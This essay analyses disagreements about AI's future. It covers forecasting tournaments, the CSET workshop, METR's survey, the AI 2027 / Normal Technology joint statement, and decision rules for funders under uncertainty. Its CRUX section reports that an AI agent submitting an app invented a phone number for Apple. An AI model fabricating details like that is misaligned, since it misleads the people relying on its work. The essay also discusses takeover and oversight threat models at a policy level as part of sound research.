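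None of this undermines the evidence about why these particular people disagreed, which was the study's purpose. The wording of the questions is a more serious problem because it affects which ones look like cruxes. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to AI risk, yet two questions about it had no value for the median person. One was whether at least four peer-reviewed examples would exist by 2030, which a concerned participant thought would be easy. Another participant said the forecast depended so heavily on who would judge the examples that it was almost meaningless.

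The answers were also unstable. In the ten-minute round, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37 per cent after two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In the longer round, the figure on a similar question was 17 per cent, below the group's starting point. Perhaps some people decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Small differences in the ranking of cruxes mean very little if a little more thought and slightly different wording can reverse the direction of an answer.

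### Early evidence on accuracy

Most of the questions from 2023 resolve at the end of 2030. The METR question could resolve earlier, but only if an evaluator concludes that AI has all three abilities in the wild. If an incident showed only one or two of them, people would probably argue about whether the crux had resolved.

The sceptics' top question is whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will put extinction risk at 5 per cent or more. By early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the survey of combinations had raised their estimates, but both were still below 5 per cent, and the other five had not changed theirs.

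Some of the tournament's questions have already resolved, so it offers an earlier test. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

A September 2025 follow-up reportedly found the same pattern more widely. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups badly underestimated near-term progress, and superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that then occurred. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a secondary source that gives the wrong year for the tournament, but the mathematics result supports the general point.

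Experts' greater accuracy on the mathematics question is weak evidence that the concerned group is also more likely to be right about catastrophe. In the tournament, the two sides often agreed about near-term AI but still disagreed about extinction. The collaboration's participants also said that AI progress in mathematics would hardly change their estimates. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent otherwise. The concerned group's median would be slightly lower, at 20 per cent instead of about 24.

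But those answers treat each event separately. A forecaster surprised by one result may reasonably attribute it to bad luck, but one who underestimates progress on several tests in a row has reason to doubt the method behind all their AI forecasts, including the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

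## Workshops and joint statements by holders of rival views

People with rival views of AI have also met to argue in person, and some have then written down what they agree on. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* were both represented at the 2025 workshop that led to the best-known attempts.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 CSET held a day-and-a-half closed workshop on AI R&D automation. Participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini.

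Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress that would level off before AI matched people in every important area. Participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and that people should start preparing now. This agreement is fairly weak, since someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent can accept both points as easily as someone who puts it at 80 per cent.

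They also agreed that AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones. Much of the evidence was anecdotal. One successful researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company described using internal tools to create about a thousand training environments for future models. Outsiders can't check these accounts, and the first doesn't show how much of a researcher's work consists of such tasks.

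The workshop's main finding was that new evidence might not settle the dispute, because each cluster has assumptions that let it explain away contrary results. For example, Toner and colleagues note that AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the models only lack good software tools and will improve sharply once developers supply them.

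In the second example, the roles are reversed. AI can do a growing share of the tasks in AI research, and people who expect fast progress see this as the start of a feedback loop. People who expect slow progress can answer that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that researchers will reach the hard ones sooner.

Both replies are reasonable, and each implies a prediction. If poor tools are the problem, computer use should improve quickly once the tools improve. If AI is automating only the easy tasks, progress should slow when those run out. Each side could put a date on its prediction before the evidence arrives, which would make the result harder to explain away. The published findings include no dated predictions of this kind.

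Participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI did automate AI research. Some found it self-evident that such an AI would be good at many other things. Others thought developers would first have to gather data and adapt the system to each new field, at considerable cost. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to how much data an AI needs to learn a new task (its *sample efficiency*) and how far it can avoid *serial experimentation*, in which each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If AI needs a lot of data and many rounds of trial and error, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automation inside them, which could give governments time to respond.

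### Indicators of AI R&D automation

Despite their doubts about evidence, participants wanted much more of it. Toner and colleagues group the indicators they proposed into three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Completing long tasks; doing "messy" tasks with unclear goals; learning new skills on the job | May give early warning | Do not measure automation directly |
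| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Give repeatable numbers | Differ from real work |
| Signs inside AI companies | Size of the tasks staff hand to AI; spending on staff and on computing; gap between internal and public models | Reflect real use | May arrive late and be secret |

The four research skills form a ladder, with strategy at the top. When their report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks (standard tests) for the top two rungs. AI can't fully automate research without those two skills, so clear evidence might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

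They think three indicators are especially valuable and fairly easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. These impressions need to be treated with caution, because developers have misjudged how much AI helps them.

An indicator can help track automation without doing much to settle the dispute. Both clusters expect AI to get better at engineering, but they differ on whether people will keep finding new kinds of research work that AI can't do. A record of how researchers' tasks change would therefore be more useful for settling the dispute. To find out whether research skills carry over to other fields, evaluators could check whether sample efficiency improves as automation increases.

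In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and recommend who should collect them. They want to measure both the extent of automation and its consequences, such as whether it speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research. They suggest reading the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work.

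The companies hold most of this information. Toner and colleagues note that neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on transparency in advanced AI does much to get it disclosed. Workshop participants generally supported more transparency but disagreed about whether to require it. Some with government experience said that companies already share information informally. A legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what companies disclose, and officials might learn less.

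### Would the results change anyone's mind?

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that tested whether particular results would bring forecasters' views closer together. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people it called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. It would count as having done so if effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

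| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. If AI succeeds at them, the gap between the groups' median forecasts shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts.

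If AI failed, though, the gap would probably not shrink. Anyone who would raise a forecast after a success has to lower it after a failure. If each group's median behaves like one person's forecast, the superforecasters' median would fall below 8 per cent after a failure and the experts' would stay close to 20, so the gap would widen slightly.

Other results would help less. Both groups thought it would mean little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

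The groups disagreed far more about effects on society, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Their written reasons help explain why. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of physical barriers and people's ability to intervene. The CSET participants had a similar disagreement about whether success in AI research would carry over to the rest of the world.

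METR treats the results as only suggestive. Eighteen people is a very small sample, and the experts weren't representative of the field. On several questions, forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed the medians a lot.

### The *Common Ground* statement

Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini had tried at the CSET workshop to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought together Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. He wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, and they revised it several times until they all thought it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and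 colleagues, 2025), on 12 November.

With this method, a sentence stays in only if everyone accepts it. Where participants differ, the text records both positions instead of averaging them as an opinion pool would. The first five of the statement's eleven points are mainly forecasts, and the other six mainly concern policy.

| | Shared claim | Difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
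| 2 | Strong AGI in the next decade would not be a normal technology | Whether developers could build it in a laboratory |
| 3 | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this says about real work |
| 4 | AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How long the failures will last |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
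| 6 | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| 7 | Present AI systems should not control critical systems | Whether later systems could earn that trust |
| 8 | Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
| 9 | Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
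| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11 | Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely |

The first two points depend on the term *strong AGI*, which the group defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do "in the cloud", and do it as well, faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team sees present developments as early signs of such a system and thinks it will probably arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the definition for the purposes of the statement, but they think any kind of AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design. They also think building it will require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. So the two sides share a definition, but the *AI 2027* team would look for strong AGI in a laboratory's latest model, while Narayanan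 and Kapoor would look for it in what AI can do after long use in the world.

The third point has a similar gap. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of the work they are meant to represent. An AI could fix bugs in a test better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* agrees that test scores exaggerate practical usefulness, but by less, and treats some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence about the automation of AI R&D.

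On the fourth point, the two sides give similar answers for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI any time soon. The *AI 2027* team agree "only barely" that it will probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates in the statement were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, so the agreement covers only a few years.

The policy points go further than the workshop's vague support for preparation. The group wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for independent researchers, and requirements for developers to disclose their safety measures. Both sides can support these because people who fear an intelligence explosion want early warning of it, and those who don't can still use the information to deal with ordinary harms.

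### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast about benchmarks has done well so far. The group said only that it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had begun to reach the top of most major benchmarks, and that many of the replacements were nearly exhausted too. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both papers, so they were partly assessing their own forecast. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, suggesting that by mid-2027, scores on benchmarks from 2026 or earlier may no longer be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

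Since both sides predicted this, it favors neither. But it leaves them without a common measure, which is one reason Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues want *open-world evaluations*, in which an AI attempts a long, messy task in a real setting and people study in detail how it went. Their project, CRUX, brings together 17 researchers.

For its first test, the team asked an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded, but it lost track of where it had stored the right login details and gave Apple an invented phone number. A person had to step in for one of these errors. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had approved it.

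This fits the forecast that AI would become very capable before it became reliable. Kapoor and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some of them found that AI agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. But the app was a single trial, as they acknowledge, and both sides could cite it as evidence. Those who expect fast progress can emphasise that an agent completed a real project with little help, while those who expect slow progress can point out that it made up a phone number and that few employers would keep a worker who did that.

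The forecast about everyday tasks is also hard to prove wrong. None of the signatories would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They might say the same if it could, so a probability would have been more useful.

The group also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In July 2026 the CRUX team reported testing this ability in AI research. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. A second attempt at one of the papers, with an OpenAI model, had similar problems.

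This evidence favours the forecast for now, but it comes from only two papers in one field, more than two years before the date in question. The forecast looks much less safe in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof without any experiment. "Independently" is also ambiguous. If an AI proves an important theorem after people choose the problem and set up the search, *AI 2027* might describe this as a machine doing science, while Narayanan and Kapoor might describe it as scientists using a tool. Unless the group says how much human help it would allow, the two sides could disagree about whether the forecast has failed.

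Some signatories have since changed their minds about timing. By the time of the statement, the *AI 2027* authors had moved their dates for strong AGI later since publishing the scenario. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved back towards earlier dates for the automated coder. That is much less than strong AGI, so the shift doesn't contradict the statement, but it makes the agreement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 look less secure.

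### The missing metrics

At the end of the statement, its signatories said they were working together on metrics that would show which of the two futures was on its way. The two teams do not appear to have published any. The nearest thing is CRUX, whose full name, Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, describes a similar aim. Its members hold a range of views about AI's future and include Kapoor, Narayanan, and two of the CSET workshop's organisers, Helen Toner and Steve Newman, but no author of *AI 2027*.

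Without agreed metrics, the two sides have to argue over whatever figures are available. For example, the *AI 2027* team compared its scenario with events and found that, overall, AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In a 2026 exchange on his newsletter, Second Thoughts, Newman argued that the most important measure was how much AI speeds up AI research, on which the team had scored progress at only 17 per cent.

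Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the score was low mostly because they had corrected their starting point. They now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo said the rate of improvement since then was similar to what they had expected. They also pointed out that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

Newman agreed that revenue mattered but thought it supported both views. OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning a combined $60 billion or so a year, which is extraordinarily high for such a young technology. But he considered it extraordinarily low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied, and took this as a sign that businesses find AI hard to integrate.

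Newman had also written that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish between them before then. He expected some evidence to do so, although it would need careful interpretation and might not be decisive. Newman changed his sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge *much*. Lifland seems right, because the two sides already disagree about how test scores relate to useful work, and researchers can study that now.

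### Is a middle ground possible?

Shortly before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against looking for a position halfway between theirs and that of *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that the two are coherent worldviews with very different accounts of how technology affects society, so mixing them risks producing "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

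Suppose a forecaster takes the arrival of superintelligence in 2028 from *AI 2027* and a forty-year wait for hospitals to adopt AI from Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will overcome obstacles to its own use, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI cannot remove many of these obstacles. The forecaster has to decide who is right about this before combining the two estimates.

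Some mixtures avoid the problem, though, including two that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept. They argue that AI's effects would be slow even if research methods improved arbitrarily fast, so rapid progress in laboratories is compatible with slow change elsewhere. They also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that readers can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect AI to spread slowly and still believe that controlling it will require a scientific breakthrough in alignment. Their warning applies to particular combinations of causal claims, which someone building a shared model could check pair by pair.

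### The exchange with Alexander

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who hold one worldview find it hard to understand the other. Their main example is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, which they attribute to Scott Alexander. They think he mostly talks past them, because the cruxes he identifies, above all self-improvement, are not theirs.

The reply disputes six claims that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor:

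1. Advanced AI will spread slowly.
2. Strict speed limits hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
4. People can control AI without aligning it.
5. Officials can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
6. They need not prepare for distant risks.

On the first claim, both sides cite data about doctors. Alexander's side cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked about different things, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

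The deeper difference is about whose adoption matters. Alexander's side thinks the boldest users will set the pace, and cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. If those three adopt AI quickly, the events of *AI 2027* can happen even if most hospitals barely change. Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in how whole professions and industries reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor are right in this case that the two sides have different cruxes, since a perfect measurement of AI use in hospitals would not affect Alexander's main argument.

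A dispute about human ability is easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander's side sees no reason why human ability should be the limit, because evolution didn't select for skill in forecasting tournaments and the best human forecasters have kept overtaking earlier ones as methods improved.

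Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their premise. They believe human ability comes from mastering tools, not from biology, so they also expect forecasters to keep improving, partly with the help of AI. They claim that enormous amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess. Their reply answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that teams of trained forecasters are already near the limit. A tournament between such teams and AI systems could test that. Both sides of the debate could accept the result as relevant, even though they disagree about why the forecasters or the AI systems would win.

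Another of Alexander's replies suggests how a shared model could include part of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of self-driving cars, which took two decades. Alexander's side responds that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and attributes the difference to how efficiently people learn from data. It would treat this efficiency as "a parameter to enter into the models" instead of a fixed speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could then enter a low value. But they would probably want a second variable for the tests that society demands before it trusts a driver, because a faster learner would still have to pass them.

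Both sides value this kind of contact. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Participants can edit the conversations before publication, so they feel freer to ask basic questions. Alexander's side describes the pair as about 75 per cent allies and 25 per cent opponents, because the two sides agree on transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

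The other 25 per cent includes choices on which none of the joint statement's eleven points takes a position, such as whether to limit who has powerful AI. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor urged officials to reject such limits, which they call *non-proliferation*, arguing that they concentrate power and make society less resilient. Alexander's side thinks that treaties between countries and limits on companies could reduce several kinds of risk at once.

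The statement also contains no compromise forecast, such as a date for strong AGI halfway between the two sides' expectations. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that their view and *AI 2027* do not blend, but the two sides still agree on a good deal. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is at least close, and that strong AGI within a decade would change everything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. A shared model could therefore branch once, with one worldview describing each branch. Its users would still need a way to tell which branch they were on, and the two sides have not agreed on one.

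## Choosing priorities when the views do not merge

Funders and officials often have to act before anyone knows which view of AI's future is right. They can use several rules to choose under such disagreement, and a small example shows when those rules lead to different choices.

Suppose a funder has money for one of three projects. *Emergency controls* would let governments halt dangerous AI development quickly. *Resilience* would strengthen hospitals, software and other systems that AI accidents or misuse could damage. *Monitoring with triggers* would pay for regular tests of AI systems and commit officials to act when the results cross an agreed threshold. The table gives each project a score for how much good it would do under each of three trajectories. All numbers in this example are invented.

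| Project | Fast takeoff | Slow diffusion | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Resilience | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 7 | 6 | 5 |

One group of advisers gives the three trajectories probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and a second group gives them 5, 65 and 30 per cent. To find a project's expected value, each group multiplies the project's score on each trajectory by that trajectory's probability and adds the results. For the first group, controls have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 6.6.

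| Project | First group | Second group | Average of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls | **6.60** | 1.80 | 4.20 | 6 |
| Resilience | 3.60 | **7.05** | 5.33 | 9 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 6.50 | 5.75 | **6.13** | **3** |

The first group would fund controls and the second would fund resilience.

### Expected value over pooled probabilities

The funder could average the two groups' probabilities and choose the project with the highest expected value, which is monitoring. This rule has the advantage of using all the advisers' beliefs about how likely each trajectory is. If the probabilities are sound, a funder who follows it over many grants can expect to do more good in total than with any other rule.

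The main objection is that the result depends on an opinion pool that neither group believes. The logarithmic pool would give the trajectories probabilities of 22, 56 and 22 per cent, and resilience would then score 6.02 to monitoring's 6.00. Monitoring is also a worse compromise for the second group, which rates it 1.3 points below resilience, than for the first, which rates it almost as high as controls.

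### Minimax regret

*Regret* is the difference between a project's score and the best score available under the same trajectory. If the funder chooses resilience and a fast takeoff follows, the regret is 10 − 1, or 9. *Minimax regret* means choosing the project whose largest regret is smallest. That project is again monitoring, which never scores more than 3 points below the best choice.

This rule needs no probabilities, so people can use it even if they never agree on any. It also protects the funder from the worst mistakes. But its main weakness is that it ignores probabilities. Even if both groups came to think that a fast takeoff had only one chance in a million, a funder following the rule would still guard against it.

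Adding an option that the funder rejects can also change the result. Suppose an adviser proposes a worldwide halt to AI development, worth 14 points under a fast takeoff and nothing otherwise. The largest regret, or shortfall from the best option, would then be 7 points for monitoring, 6 for controls and 8 for the halt. The funder would reject the halt but switch from monitoring to controls.

### Robust decision making

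A *robust action* does acceptably well under every trajectory considered. Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method in which analysts test a plan under many trajectories, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan and test it again. If the funder requires a score of at least 5 under every trajectory, only monitoring qualifies.

This method is attractive because rivals can work on it together. They can ask whether a plan would survive a fast takeoff without agreeing on how likely one is, and if the plan would fail, they can see what to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of *resilience* has a similar aim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they want policymakers to react nimbly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

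The drawback is that somebody must choose the trajectories and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, no project would pass. A robust plan may also be mediocre. Monitoring, for example, isn't the best choice under any of the three trajectories.

### Dividing resources among worldviews

A funder with more money could pay for several projects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, divides its money among worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that its staff find several worldviews plausible and think none is clearly much better than the rest. These worldviews include moral judgements, such as how much animals matter compared with people, and beliefs about facts and strategy. Open Philanthropy's original *Worldview Diversification* argued that any of these worldviews might look misguided with perfect information, or even after better reasoning about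 the information already available.

Dividing money makes most sense when each project has diminishing returns. If half the budget buys half the benefit, splitting the money between controls and resilience gives an average expected value of 4.8, which is worse than spending everything on monitoring. If half the budget buys 70 per cent of the benefit, the split is worth 6.7, which is better. Splitting the money also lets each group pursue its own plan properly.

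Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that separate budgets imply inconsistent values. Suppose that this year the last $1 million in one budget buys one unit of protection against catastrophe, and the last $1 million in another retrains 100 workers. Next year the same sum will buy only half a unit of protection but still retrain 100 workers. A funder who moved $1 million into protection this year and $1 million back into retraining next year would gain half a unit of protection and retrain just as many workers, but fixed budgets rule this out. Sempere acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than the simple version, but thinks a 2017 post by the organisation showed signs of the same problem.

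Projects can also undermine each other. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, a funder who supported both controls and resilience might be paying to repair damage that the controls it funded had caused.

### When the payoffs are wrong

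Monitoring has done well so far partly because it scores 7 under a fast takeoff, but that score depends on officials reacting in time. Suppose they need months to interpret a warning and agree on a response, and monitoring therefore scores only 3. Its average expected value falls to 4.8, which puts resilience first with 5.3. Monitoring's largest regret rises to 7, so controls become the best choice under minimax regret. No project reaches the pass mark of 5 under every trajectory. Splitting the money evenly between controls and resilience has a largest regret of 4.5, lower than that of any single project, even if half the money buys only half the benefit.

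The ranking changed because of a fact about how governments work, although neither group changed its forecast. Merged forecasts of AI progress do not include that fact. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a 20 per cent chance of an event gives them little information about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a trajectory would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy.

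Advisers may also disagree about the scores. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about drastic measures, controls might score −4 under slow diffusion instead of 2. The expected value of controls for the first group would then fall to 4.8, so even advisers who think a fast takeoff is likely would prefer monitoring, provided it works in time.

Some payoffs are easier to investigate than trajectories. A government could rehearse its response to an alarming test result and time how long it took. Suppose the funder thinks monitoring is equally likely to score 7 or 3 under a fast takeoff. If a rehearsal showed which score was right before the funder chose, the expected result under the averaged probabilities would rise from about 5.5 to 5.7. Learning the true trajectory would raise it to 8.25, but no forecaster can provide that, whereas a rehearsal might take only a few days.

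### RAND's recommendations

Sarma and colleagues' advice, mainly for American officials, is closest to robust decision making, though they do not recommend a single decision rule. They first advise using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to do the same for AI by planning for trajectories that are plausible, serious and demanding, especially those nobody has prepared for.

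They separate investments that help in every scenario from those that make sense only on some timelines. The first kind includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict safety requirements in the near future depend on short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on longer ones. For different policies, they recommend different kinds of evidence:

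| Policy | What should prompt action | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A dangerous capability, even before the system is on sale | Officials need access to unreleased systems |
| Research, skills and infrastructure | Nothing in particular; support should be continuous | Stopping and starting is expensive |
| Help for workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Benefit and retraining systems take years to build |

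Sarma and colleagues also want clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. But Sarma and colleagues warn against tying an automatic response to such indicators. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the top of tests designed to stay difficult, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people then argue about what crossing them means.

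This caution is reasonable, but it makes late monitoring more likely. A trigger that only starts a discussion may be too slow in a fast takeoff. Officials could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance who must meet, how soon, and which powers they will have, while leaving the decision open. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

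They are also cautious about the common argument that preparing too little for AGI would do far more harm than preparing too much. A failure to prepare would be obvious after a disaster, but the harms of excessive precaution are easy to miss. These include research that nobody pursues, rules that small firms cannot afford to follow, and weaker defences against present dangers. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any spending on safety. These hidden harms are a reason to doubt that unnecessary controls in the invented example would score as high as zero.

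Sarma and colleagues recommend structured disagreement over consensus. Decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values, because each calls for a different response. More testing might settle a dispute about facts, but it wouldn't settle how much economic growth an official should give up for safety.

### Scenario planning and theories of victory

Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, makes a similar case for scenario planning on existential risk. Experts disagree too much to be reliable, and forecasters have no comparable past events to start from. Metaculus forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different questions was more favourable. Katzke therefore wants strategists to test plans against several futures, and to use forecasting to choose between futures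 when no plan works in all of them.

Planners build these futures from *strategic parameters*, features of the world that affect which policies would work. For example, Katzke combines three timelines for AGI (about 5 years, about 20 years, and business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine scenarios. Someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but prefer the earlier date if making AGI safe turned out to be easy. A planner who scored the two parameters separately would miss this.

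The planner also needs a standard for judging each result. Threat models describe what to avoid, but Katzke thinks a *theory of victory*, which describes a way for humanity to avoid existential catastrophe, may be more useful because planning for one outcome is easier than planning against many. Some theories of victory, such as strong international regulation, could guide action in many scenarios, while others work only if alignment is easy.

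A theory of victory should be plausible, action-guiding and *sustainable*, meaning that risk keeps falling. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year gives a total risk of about 63 per cent over a century. If the annual risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. Katzke allows that a less sustainable plan might be worth pursuing first if it made time for a better one.

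This adds a description of success, which a merged probability of catastrophe lacks. But rival camps may disagree about what success is. A theory that ends with a few closely supervised AI developers might reassure someone who fears a fast takeoff, but Narayanan and Kapoor would see a dangerous concentration of power. Katzke also accepts that reducing existential risk from AI isn't the same as doing the most good, so a planner with other aims would have to score the scenarios differently.

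### Limits of agreeing on what to do

Measures that suit every worldview may be the modest ones. The signatories of *Common Ground* could agree on audits, for example, but not on who should have powerful AI. The robust investments that Sarma and colleagues list are also modest compared with halting a training run or rebuilding the benefits system. Modest measures can still be valuable, and a funder may do well to start with them, but agreement on them doesn't show that they would be enough.

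The two sides disagree again over the more expensive choices. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a defence of the normal-technology view, calls for heavy investment in resilience. It argues that restricting who can have AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If governments delay, they may be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well. The AI Futures Project wants governments to prepare for speculative and distant risks too, so a government with a limited budget would have to choose between the two sides' priorities.

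Pooling can also hide a rare trajectory that matters more than all the others. Suppose a fourth trajectory leads to a catastrophe that only emergency controls could prevent, and preventing it is worth 1,000 points. With the averaged probabilities and the original scores, monitoring remains the best choice until this trajectory's probability reaches about 0.2 per cent, when controls become the best choice. If planners include this trajectory under "fast takeoff", with a typical score of 10, they will not notice that the decision depends on it.

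Listing the rare trajectory on its own line shows the problem but doesn't solve it. Few people can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from 0.3 per cent, and changing the survey format can shift such estimates by much more than that. The funder might reasonably buy some protection without claiming to know the exact probability.

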